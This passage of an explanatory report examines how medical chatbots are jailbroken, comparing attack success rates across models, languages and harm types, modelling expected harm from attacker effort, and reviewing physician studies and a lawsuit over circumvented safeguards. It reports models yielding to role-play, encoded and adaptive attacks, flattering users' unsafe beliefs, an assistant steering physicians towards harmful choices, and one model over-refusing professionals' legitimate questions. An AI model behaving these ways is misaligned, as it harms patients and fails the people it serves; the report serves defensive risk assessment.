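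| Huang and colleagues: unethical help | Claude Sonnet 4: 38% | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B: 100% |
| Yang and colleagues: dubious health claims | GPT-4o with reasoning, in Microsoft Copilot: 70% | DeepSeek-V3: 100% |
| Pan and colleagues: correct exam answers lost | o4-mini: 69% | Open-source models: 98% on average |
| Hussain and colleagues: health misinformation | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 80.7% | Llama 3.1 8B: 89.0% |
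| Joy and Farhan: agreement with unsafe beliefs | GPT-5.4-Mini: 21.9% | Gemma 3 4B: 67.9% |

Results vary widely by model in some of these tests. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave harmful help 63% of the time, compared with 100% for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but the researchers also found it oversensitive. It doubted users' claimed identities and sent them to other sources, which would frustrate a professional with a legitimate question.

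A model's medical skill is a poor predictor of how well it resists attacks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of GPT-4o in Copilot each diagnosed 64% of real hospital cases fully correctly, but DeepSeek-R1 eventually wrote 98% of the dubious claims, compared with 70% for the GPT model. Although DeepSeek-R1 was very easy to persuade in these tests, it was relatively hard to confuse, and was one of the two models that lasted longest against DAS's altered exam questions.

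Joy and Farhan found that MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, agreed with unsafe beliefs under pressure less often than the original, which complicates the earlier evidence that medical training weakens refusals. The smallest MedGemma agreed 46.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the smallest Gemma 3. Most of that improvement came from noncommittal answers, which rose from 15.7% to 33.6%, while clearly safe answers rose only from 16.4% to 20.2%. A patient who gets a vague answer about an urgent symptom may still stay at home.

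Newer models do not always do better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newest models in Joy and Farhan's study, agreed with unsafe beliefs in 66.1% of its answers, close to the worst result. GPT-5.4-Mini had by far the best result, but it still agreed with an unsafe belief at least once in about half of the conversations.

None of these medical studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from general attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals from ten categories. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of a panel of five language models agreed that it was. In the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, 5.76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had a higher rate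 than Fable 5 although it was the newer model.

These rates are far lower than those in the medical studies. Most of the attacks that still worked were adaptive, meaning that software revised the request after each refusal. The models were much better at resisting reframed requests, which Huang, Yang and Buskila relied on. If the same is true of medical requests, the simplest attacks would be much less effective against products built on these models, but a persistent attacker with the right software would still sometimes succeed. This is a guess until someone repeats the medical tests on these models.

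### Differences between languages

Most of the evidence comes from English, and other languages may be less well protected. *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, 2026) tested GPT-4 in April 2024 with 1,000 harmful questions about violence, self-harm and drugs. Each question was translated into English, Spanish and Hindi versions and disguised in two simple codes, for 6,000 attempts in total. Human reviewers judged the answers. Undisguised questions succeeded less than 5% of the time in every language.

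| Language | First code | Second code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 78.7% | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| English | 69.9% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| Spanish | 65.9% | 54.0% | 60.0% |

Such gaps are often attributed to companies doing most of their safety training in English. That fits the Hindi result but not the Spanish one, since Spanish was harder to attack than English. The Hindi questions were also written in Latin letters instead of the usual Hindi script, which may have affected the result. The attack takes more effort than ordinary typing because the user has to encode each question, teach the model the code with examples and decode the answer. A distressed patient is unlikely to go through these steps, although a short program can do them.

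*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar et al., 2025) compared 13 models in 15 languages on 28,800 medical tasks. One test told the models to say when they were unsure, and measured how often they did so instead of answering wrongly. Every model did worst in the group of languages with the least training text (Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali). Phi-4-mini's score fell from 90.7% in a middle group of languages to 24.5% in this group, while DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 90.7% to 84.0%.

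Nobody attacked the models in that test, so it does not measure how easy they are to jailbreak. But it suggests that a health service working in Swahili or Somali should not rely on safety results obtained in English, especially for a small model. Hindi is less clear because Joshi treats it as a language with few resources, while Ghosh and colleagues put it in the best-supported group alongside English.

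### Differences between kinds of harm

In several of the studies, the type of harm made little difference to how often attacks succeeded. Huang and colleagues' success rates ranged from 76% to 91% across eight subjects, and Hussain and colleagues' success rates for three false claims were within two percentage points of each other. Joshi's attempts succeeded 71% of the time for violence, 68% for drugs and 66% for self-harm, averaged over both codes and all three languages.

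These similarities may be misleading, because an attack that works nearly every time defeats both weak and fairly good guardrails, which can hide the differences between them. Buskila's attacks were much weaker and had very uneven results.

| Forbidden answer from MedGemma-4B | Plain question | Average of all six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on whether two drugs are safe together | 87% | 83% |
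| Definite diagnosis | 33% | 54% |
| Specific dose | 17% | 33% |
| Specific treatment | 5% | 15% |
| Advice that emergency care is unnecessary | 2% | 5% |

Whether an attack succeeded depended far more on the subject of the question than on its wording. The model hardly ever told people to skip emergency care, but it rarely followed its rule against judging drug combinations. Many of those judgements may have been correct, though a success rate counts them the same as dangerous ones. In one example, the model warned that ibuprofen is generally unsafe with warfarin, which is sound advice even though its documentation leaves such judgements to clinicians.

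No single wording worked best for every purpose. The study pretext was very effective for diagnoses and doses but useless for emergencies. Attributing an unsafe claim to a doctor was the only method that substantially weakened the emergency rule, raising the rate of violations from 2% to 25%. The same method made the model more cautious about drug combinations, perhaps because a request to confirm someone else's claim invites disagreement. A hospital that tests one kind of manipulation on one kind of question could therefore easily misjudge both.

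Joy and Farhan also found that their models were most likely to give way when patients played down serious symptoms or resisted seeking care, and least likely when patients demanded medicines or treatments. This seems to conflict with MedGemma-4B's strong emergency rule, but Buskila asked each question once in a fresh conversation, while Joy and Farhan's patients kept arguing.

### Is medicine easier to attack than other fields?

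In one direct comparison, Huang and colleagues used the same kind of role-play to ask about bomb-making, and the models resisted much better than they did on medical ethics. They suggest this is because bomb-making is a clear-cut case that appears often in safety training, whereas breaches of medical ethics take many forms and human trainers may disagree about them. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that one model was much easier to jailbreak outside its best-defended category.

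The results on mental health are mixed. Of the eight topics Huang and colleagues tested, attacks seeking encouragement of suicide among minors succeeded most often, at 91%, but with only 21 conversations per topic the lead is small. Joshi found self-harm slightly harder to attack than violence. Both studies used general chatbots, and a company building a mental-health assistant may add protections against these requests.

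None of these experiments included the same attacks on a legal or financial assistant, so they cannot show whether medical assistants are easier to attack. The closest comparison is *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which reports 3,000 prompt injection trials on industrial paperwork tasks such as customs classification, procurement and the labelling of hazardous substances. The attacks succeeded 65.1% of the time overall, and the rate varied little between tasks, from 59.0% to 70.4%.

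The attacker's goal affected success rates more than the task did. Attempts to make the model write false information succeeded most often in every task, at rates from 74% to 97%. Lee and colleagues' attack also aimed at false content, and its 94.4% success rate falls within that range. The two studies used different models and methods, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that medical advice is better protected than a customs form.

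## Why does low attacker effort raise risk?

Low attacker effort raises risk mainly because more people are willing to attempt an easy attack. An attack success rate doesn't measure this willingness, because it covers only attacks that researchers chose to carry out. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people would try, how long they would keep trying and what would happen if they succeeded.

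### How effort enters expected harm

Expected harm is the average amount of harm over a period such as a year, allowing for the chance that there is none. For misuse of a chatbot, it is the product of four quantities:

**expected harm = people inclined to misuse the system × share willing to spend the effort needed × chance that success leads to harm × severity of the harm**

Researchers use similar formulas for other kinds of misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. The version above has a separate term for willingness because that is what attacker effort affects.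 For simplicity, it assumes that everyone who puts in the effort succeeds.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people a year are inclined to misuse a health chatbot. Of these, 600 would keep trying for 5 minutes, 100 for an hour and 10 for 7 hours. Suppose also that 1% of successes harm someone.

| Effort needed to break the system | Users who persist | Expected cases of harm per year |
|---|---|---|
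| 5 minutes | 600 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 1 |
| 7 hours | 10 | 0.1 |

The system that takes 7 hours to jailbreak would be as dangerous as the one that takes 5 minutes only if the harm it risked were 60 times as severe. A large service could plausibly have 1,000 users inclined to try a jailbreak. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, so one in 300,000 of them would be enough to reach that number.

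The result depends on how quickly people give up. If 500 of the 600 would persist for 7 hours, making the system harder to break would prevent little harm, because the extra effort deters only people who would have persisted before but now give up. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that raising the cost of acquiring dangerous AI capabilities affects actors who are close to giving up, and that falling costs steadily enlarge the group for whom the capabilities are worth having.

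The example's least realistic assumption is that every user has the same 1% chance of causing harm. People who would spend 7 hours on a jailbreak are probably more determined to act on the answer. If 20% of those ten users caused harm, and still only 1% of the rest, the expected cases would be 7.9, 2.9 and 2. The 5-minute system would then be about 4 times as dangerous as the 7-hour one, rather than 60 times, because a demanding guardrail is better at stopping casual users than determined ones.

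The number of inclined users is also very hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one type of attack, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities. Estimates for medical chatbots would probably be no better, since they lack cybercrime's long record of reported incidents.

Deployers have more control over who can reach the system. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model with a public interface. The factor is lower for restricted access. It can be higher for downloadable weights, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. By the same reasoning, a note-writing tool behind a staff login should have a lower factor than a health chatbot open to the public.

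### What one published jailbreak changes

In the example, finding a jailbreak takes 7 hours. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes 5 minutes to copy, nobody else has to find one. The number of users who persist rises from 10 to 600 and the expected harm rises from 0.1 cases to 6, although the model and its users haven't changed. If experts take a long time to find a jailbreak in a test, that is therefore reassuring only as long as nobody shares a working method.

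The worst outcome, a rise to 6 cases, assumes that every inclined user sees the jailbreak and that it works all year. If the company repairs the fault after a week, the expected harm for the year is about 0.2 cases, twice the original figure. If the repair takes six months, it is about 3 cases. Quick repair can therefore preserve most of the benefit of a guardrail that was hard to break.

### The uplift model

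In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) treat effort as a continuous quantity instead of three fixed levels. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. AISI, one of the organisations behind the paper, says in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim is to connect red-team results to decisions about releasing a model.

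The model is about large-scale harm, such as a biological attack, by novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It uses three curves, all measured in time:

- The **time-cost curve** gives a novice's chance of success after a certain amount of time. There is one curve for a world without the AI system and another for the system with no safeguards.
- The **willingness-to-pay distribution** describes how much time different novices would spend before giving up.
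- The **safeguard evasion curve** gives the time needed to get a certain number of harmful requests answered. Red-teamers produce it by working through a representative set of requests while the developer records how long they take and how useful the answers are.

The risk in any of these situations is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The time-cost curve is *p*(*t*) and the willingness-to-pay distribution is *f*(*t*). The integral averages the chance of success over novices who give up at different times.

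Safeguards shift *p*(*t*), a novice's chance of success after *t* days, to the right. Without them, a novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success, and more novices give up before they succeed.

The last step is to subtract the risk that would exist if nobody had released the system:

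uplift = *R*(system with safeguards) − *R*(no system)

The paper's equation for the risk without an AI system uses the curve for the unguarded system. This must be a misprint, because the definitions and the rest of the method require the curve without AI.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices begin an attempt each year, nobody can succeed before a certain day, and everyone who keeps going until then has a 10% chance of success.

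| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 80 | 4 | 0.4 |
| System without safeguards | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| System with safeguards that take 30 days to evade | 50 | 10 | 1 |

Safeguards reduce the uplift from 4.6 successes a year to 0.6. But if a universal jailbreak takes one day to obtain and then works on every request, the novices need only 21 days, and the safeguards lose nearly all their benefit.

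Clymer and colleagues measure account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the red team's work. A second team estimates how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the evasion curve.

They describe their model as a toy model with very uncertain inputs and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. But they argue that a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk rather than understate it. For example, the red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they represent, so that real novices would take longer. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for producing a trustworthy number.

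### Which parts carry over to medical advice

The distribution of how long attackers will keep trying applies directly to medicine, since patients and clinicians also differ in how long they will persist. Estimates of medical risk must also subtract existing risk, because people gave and followed dangerous medical advice long before chatbots. Adding the time lost to bans to the estimate of attacker effort works wherever users have to log in.

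Other parts of the model do not fit medical AI. The model assumes that a novice must spend at least two weeks and get many requests answered to have any chance of causing harm, but someone who wants a dangerous dose may need only one answer. The evasion curve then reduces to a single point, the time it takes to get that answer.

The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. This is reasonable for people planning a large attack, who have presumably decided to act before opening a chatbot. But a patient may decide to argue with a chatbot only after it refuses a request, and a hurried clinician may argue with one because it is already open. In medicine, low effort can therefore increase the number of people who try as well as the share who persist.

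The model measures an attacker's effort only in time, including the time added by bans. A deployer who measured only time would underestimate how much the risk of being caught protects a tool behind a hospital login.

The biggest effect of low attacker effort is that a company has less time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because novices still had a lot of work to do, so a developer who responded within a month would be in time. But a person who gets wrong dosage advice from a chatbot could act on it the same evening, and even a fix the next day would protect only later users.

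Clymer and colleagues themselves say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm, when the harm follows quickly, or when there are many routes to it. All three are true of medical advice. To cover the many routes, they suggest testing requests that are especially easy or especially close to harmless use, assuming that a system that withstands those will withstand the rest. For example, a hospital could test questions about slightly wrong doses of common drugs.

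### How effort relates to severity

The jailbreak is only one part of an attacker's work, and its share varies greatly between kinds of harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) show how much work can remain after a model complies with a request. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading language models with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

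Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out a moderate benefit. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in the laboratory, and most still did not finish. Raising the time needed for a jailbreak from 5 minutes to 7 hours would have increased that total by about 4%. If someone can act on a dangerous dose within 10 minutes because the medicine is already in the house, the same change would increase the total from 15 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 29 times as long. In medicine, the jailbreak may be most of the attacker's effort, so making it harder could deter a much larger share of people.

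Some medical misuse takes further work after the jailbreak. A patient who wants a new prescription drug from Doctronic still has to get past a physician and a pharmacist after falsifying the note. A clinician with a note-writing tool has less to do, because the patient is already in the room and the clinician can prescribe.

The contrast with biology may also be smaller now than in the trial, which used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) and found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that newer models did better. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, attackers' inexperience protects the public less than people often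 assume, though even basic laboratory work takes far longer than swallowing a tablet.

Biological jailbreaks may still be more dangerous than medical ones. Suppose ten people spend 7 hours breaking a model's biological safeguards, each then has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an attack, and an attack kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100, compared with 6 cases of harm, not all fatal, from the 5-minute health chatbot. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a company might reasonably put its strongest defences around biology even though few attackers would get far.

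Prioritizing catastrophic risks can leave smaller, more common harms with little attention. Anterola and colleagues write that the main frontier companies track three risk categories: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They also cite laws in California and New York that require companies to address catastrophic risks, which include death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Jailbreaks that hurt patients one at a time would probably fall outside that definition, even if they hurt many patients over a year.

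### Why medical device security rates exploitability

Engineers who assess the safety of a medical device usually estimate the probability that a part will fail. For example, an infusion pump's battery might fail in one pump out of 10,000 each year. Past failures are a good guide to future ones because nobody chooses when a battery fails, and publishing an article about the failures does not make them more likely.

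Attackers choose which flaws to exploit, and they copy methods that work. A flaw that nobody has used for five years may be widely used a week after someone describes it online. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's current guidance for companies seeking to sell a device, states that "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from historical data or modelling. It therefore recommends rating exploitability instead, defined as the "feasibility or ease and technical means" by which a threat can exploit a vulnerability. Companies should carry out this security assessment alongside the usual safety assessment.

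The FDA's earlier guidance on devices already in use suggests combining the two ratings in a grid, with exploitability on one axis and severity of patient harm on the other. Severity has five levels, from temporary discomfort to death. The manufacturer uses the grid to decide whether the risk is "controlled", meaning acceptable, or "uncontrolled". A manufacturer with no data on probability may also assume that an attack is certain, but the FDA prefers a rating of exploitability. Assuming certainty would treat a 5-minute attack and a 7-hour attack as equally urgent if they could cause the same injury.

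The expected-harm formula includes the number of people who will attack, which nobody can count in advance. Exploitability is a substitute that a red team can test. Its disadvantage is that an attack may be easy even if nobody wants to carry it out. For example, a jailbreak that makes a travel clinic's chatbot recommend a sunscreen is highly exploitable, but hardly anyone has a reason to use it.

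In one of the FDA's examples, an unauthorised person could reprogram an implanted device such as a defibrillator. The manufacturer knows of no attacks and rates exploitability as moderate, but the FDA still classes the risk as uncontrolled because the result could be death. This approach is stricter than that of Utah officials, who cited the absence of serious reported incidents as evidence that the Doctronic pilot was safe.

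The 2026 guidance also says that once a penetration tester (a security expert hired to break in) has exploited a flaw, attackers are likely to get better at exploiting it over the device's life. This concern applies well to jailbreaks because copying one takes far less effort than finding it.

Some researchers would not go as far as the FDA's statement that likelihood cannot be quantified. Anterola and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both try to quantify it for cyberattacks, though their caveats mostly support the agency. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a numerical limit for biological risk.

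The guidance is not binding and applies only to medical devices, so it does not cover note-writing tools and general chatbots that do not count as devices. The FDA also suggests using an older version of CVSS for ratings, which ignores how long a jailbreak takes and how many attempts it needs. A hospital could still use the grid with measured times in place of the CVSS rating.

### Could the attacker get the same answer elsewhere?

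Companies can object that a jailbreak does little harm if the attacker could get the same answer from a search engine or an unguarded open model. Heidi's head of security made a version of this argument when he compared his product with general chatbots. If the objection is right, a low-effort jailbreak may not increase risk, because the attacker already had an equally easy alternative.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares a strong model that normally refuses harmful requests with a weak model that does not. It defines misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks that an attacker can complete by attacking the strong model, minus the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If a jailbroken commercial model completes 85 of 100 tasks and a free open model completes 80, the attack success rate is 85% but the uplift is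 only 5 percentage points.

Many safety tests reveal very little about how much extra help a jailbreak gives an attacker. Brown and colleagues found that internet searches and unguarded open models were enough to solve most of the tasks in existing tests. They then selected 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong. An attack that disguised the purpose of the request raised GPT-5's rate of correct answers on these questions from 1.3% to 50.6%. Jailbreaking a strong model can therefore give an attacker a lot of extra help, but only with tasks that are hard without it.

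Most dangerous medical questions are easy to answer without a health chatbot. Standard drug references list toxic doses, and a small open model can probably repeat many of them. Jailbreaking a health chatbot may therefore give almost no extra help to a person who only wants the information.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team reports rarely measure what people could have done with conventional tools. Mindgard's reports don't measure this either. Lee and colleagues' study of tampered messages had controls, but these compared an attacked model with the same model when it wasn't attacked. This comparison shows that the attack worked, but it doesn't rule out that the attacker could have misled a patient in another way.

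The objection is much weaker when the attacker wants something other than text. Brown and colleagues' definition does not specify the task. If the task is to place a false dose in the note that a physician reads before a visit, an open model cannot complete it alone because, unlike a deployed medical product, it is not connected to the clinic's software. The deployed product may also hold the patient's records, which lets it write a false statement that fits the patient and store it where other clinicians will find it. Some products can also send prescription renewals to a pharmacy.

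Patients also have more reason to trust an answer from their own health service than one from an unknown model. This matters most when the attacker and the victim are different people, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. A patient in that position is not looking for bad advice, so the existence of an unguarded model elsewhere would not make them any safer.

A jailbroken medical product adds only part of the total harm, because people can already deceive without AI. A patient can lie to a physician or forge a specialist's letter, and a dishonest clinician can type a false note. The jailbreak should be compared with these older methods. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people with ordinary tools, people with the AI system, and the system alone, using safe substitutes for harmful tasks. A medical version could ask volunteers to get a false dose past a physician in a simulated clinic,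 some using the chatbot and others relying on their own story.

A model's power to act also depends on the software around it, such as the separate list of permitted drugs that Doctronic describes for Utah. Sytsma argues that, in the long run, controlling what turns an AI capability into harm will matter more than controlling the models. In medicine, that includes access to prescriptions and patient records, which a health service can still protect even if every patient has an unguarded model at home.

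## When does a manipulated answer harm a patient?

A forbidden answer rarely injures anyone by itself. Someone has to see it, believe it and be able to act on it, and the mistake has to get past any later checks. These four conditions determine the chance that a successful attack leads to harm, which is one term of the expected-harm formula. An attack success rate does not measure any of them.

The chance that a falsified note leads to harm is the product of the chances at each step. As an invented example, suppose physicians read 90% of the notes that patients have falsified, believe half of those they read, and prescribe the wrong dose on 80% of those they believe. Pharmacists then miss half of the resulting errors. A falsified note would lead to a wrong dose 18% of the time, compared with 36% without the pharmacists. Even a mediocre check can halve the harm if it doesn't fail in the same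 cases as the other checks. A pharmacist who relied on the same falsified note would add little protection.

### The path for each kind of attacker

| Attacker | Who sees the output | Why they might believe it | What acting on it requires | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed user | The user | They asked for it | Often nobody else's agreement | Often none |
| Patient seeking a drug | A physician, or renewal software | It looks like the system's own finding | A prescription | Pharmacist, drug database |
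| Hurried clinician | The clinician | It comes from an approved tool | Authority the clinician already has | Pharmacist, colleagues |
| Person who passes on a manipulated chat | A second person | They trust the service | Whatever that person can do alone | Perhaps a doctor or relative |
| Outsider who tampers with what the model reads | Any clinician or patient using the tool | Nothing looks unusual | Depends on the reader | The usual ones, but nobody knows to look |

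A manipulated answer can harm a patient most directly when a distressed user jailbreaks the system and reads the answer themselves. If they are alone, as they may be, preventing harm depends almost entirely on the guardrail.

A patient who wants a prescription drug has to get past more steps, and the deployer decides how many. As Utah's pilot moves from full physician review to random sampling, the automatic checks will have to catch errors that a physician might have caught.

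A hurried clinician can complete the first three steps alone in a minute or two. A pharmacist or colleague may still question the order, but they see only the order, not the exchange with the AI system that led to it.

The last two attackers need someone else to trust the manipulated answer. Lee and colleagues' experiment with tampered messages did not test whether a real person would believe the advice, because the researchers wrote the patient's side of each conversation. An outsider's attack can also reach far more people than the others, because one planted document may affect every clinician whose tool reads it.

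### Can physicians catch a misleading assistant?

Doctronic and the Utah officials both rely on physicians to stop a bad recommendation, but Mindgard did not test whether they would.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the judgement of 225 physicians from 42 countries. All had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as severe brain injury. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with help from an AI assistant.

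Every physician used two versions of the same model without being told that they differed. The researchers had instructed one version, the adversarial assistant, to steer physicians towards harmful choices and the other, the aligned assistant, to steer them towards correct ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which choices were harmful and which were correct. The results cover 2,485 decisions.

| | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
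|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial assistant, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

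These specialists were working in their own field and had full authority to reject the advice, yet they chose the harmful option about half the time. This is strong evidence that a physician's approval is not a sufficient safeguard. A generalist reviewing an unfamiliar case would have less knowledge for recognizing bad advice. Most of the physicians who were misled would have had no reason to report a fault, so a hospital that relied on staff complaints would have missed most of the cases.

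The researchers wrote the assistant's instructions themselves, which put them in the position of a dishonest deployer or of an attacker who had already succeeded. The 49% therefore describes what happens after a successful attack. The experiment did not measure how easily, if at all, a patient or an outsider could carry out such an attack on a working product.

The 2% rate of harmful decisions also comes from physicians whose aligned assistant was pushing them towards the right answer. A comparison with unaided physicians would probably show a smaller gap.

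It is unclear how well the result applies to a falsified note like Doctronic's. A conversational assistant can answer doubts and repeat its claim, whereas a false statement in a note appears only once. A physician who checks the dose in a reference book will catch the error. But a physician who approves many routine notes a day may read each one for only a few seconds, and the experiment did not test that either.

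Another trial shows that physicians do not accept all of an AI assistant's advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They did better with access to GPT-5.4, which had no instructions to mislead them, than with conventional resources. Yet they often left out good recommendations from the model, and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the assistant averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it.

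Physicians followed much bad advice in Barrit and colleagues' study but ignored much good advice in Wu and colleagues' study. This may be because the first assistant argued against the physician's view, while the second only answered questions. It is also easier to leave a useful item out of a written plan than to resist a persuasive argument for the wrong treatment. If that is right, reviewers may be more vulnerable to a manipulated assistant than their everyday scepticism suggests.

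### What do readers without medical training believe?

Patients have less knowledge to check an answer against. In *The Goofy Game*, Puccio, Castagna and colleagues (2026) used a role-play attack to make models give misleading medical advice while sounding professional. A physician chose nine ordinary clinical questions, on subjects such as insomnia, reflux and type 1 diabetes. In September 2025, the attack worked on all six models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

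The researchers then showed the answers to 22 graduate students with no clinical training. For each question, the students saw four answers and picked the most suitable one, or chose "None of them". They did not know that all four answers came from manipulated models. No more than five students (22.7%) chose "None of them" on any one question, and on at least one question nobody did. On the question about reflux, 13 students picked the same misleading answer. Some answers cited online references, which the students admitted they had not checked.

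The result suggests that manipulated advice can look credible to an educated reader, but the study design favoured that outcome. The researchers had selected the most plausible answers in advance. Asking people to choose the best of four options also encourages them to pick one, even if they doubt all of them.

More importantly, the students never saw a correct answer. If one of the four answers had come from an unmanipulated model, they might have preferred it, or they might have rejected it as often as the others, which would suggest they could not tell good advice from bad. With only 22 students, all of them graduates, the percentages are rough and may not apply to older or less educated patients.

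Puccio and colleagues also say that the study shows how people with minimal skill can exploit the models. The students only read answers and did not attack anything, so the reader study does not support this claim. It is still plausible, because the attack relies on copying a published text, which anyone can do.

The fact that people rate an answer as credible on a questionnaire also does not mean that they would act on it. The University of Oxford (2026) described a study in which people worked through medical scenarios written by doctors. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than those who searched online or relied on their own judgement. Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

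Participants often did not know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good and poor recommendations. Some good advice evidently did not influence what participants decided. Some bad advice would probably have no effect either, so an attack that manipulates the model's answer may still not change what a patient does. This is less reassuring when the user wanted the forbidden answer from the start.

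### Lawsuits over circumvented safeguards

The best-known case involving a circumvented safeguard is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025).

According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2025), Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about suicidal thoughts. The chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and it gave details that it should have withheld. OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. If that is correct, the company had a later check that detected the danger but did not end the conversations.

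OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that Raine had described risk factors for self-harm dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

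The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company's lawyers also argued that Raine had deliberately worked around the safety filters by disguising the purpose of the requests. The terms of use forbid users to bypass safety measures. According to Gizmodo, citing an NBC News account of the filing, OpenAI said Raine had also broken the rules against using ChatGPT for self-harm and against minors using it without a parent's permission. In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

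Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing. Carrier Management quotes him as saying that OpenAI was blaming Raine for breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing the GPT-4o model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

The two sides disagree more about who is to blame for the circumvention than about the facts. The parents say in their own suit that Raine got around the safeguards, according to Storyboard18, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI sees this as misuse by the user, while the family sees it as evidence that the product was defective.

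The effort needed to get past the guardrail matters in that dispute. A company can reasonably say that it could not have planned for every determined user if the circumvention took expertise and hours of work. But in several of the controlled tests, a plausible excuse and some persistence were enough, and a company should expect distressed users to get past a guardrail that weak. The guardrail is supposed to protect people in crisis, and the terms of use do little to protect them.

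Whether the chatbot caused the harm is a separate question, and the court would have to consider what would probably have happened without the chatbot. The numbers of warnings and flagged messages don't settle that. The published accounts also come from two parties with opposite interests.

In February 2026 a judge combined Raine's case with 11 others so that one trial judge could manage them, and paused all 12 until the court had assigned that judge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported combining the cases, and the Raine side opposed it. The plaintiffs who requested this argue that ChatGPT's design was dangerous because it mirrored users' emotions, remembered intimate details and encouraged dependence. They do not base their shared argument on jailbreaks. They also note that appeal courts have so far given little guidance on harm from chatbots.

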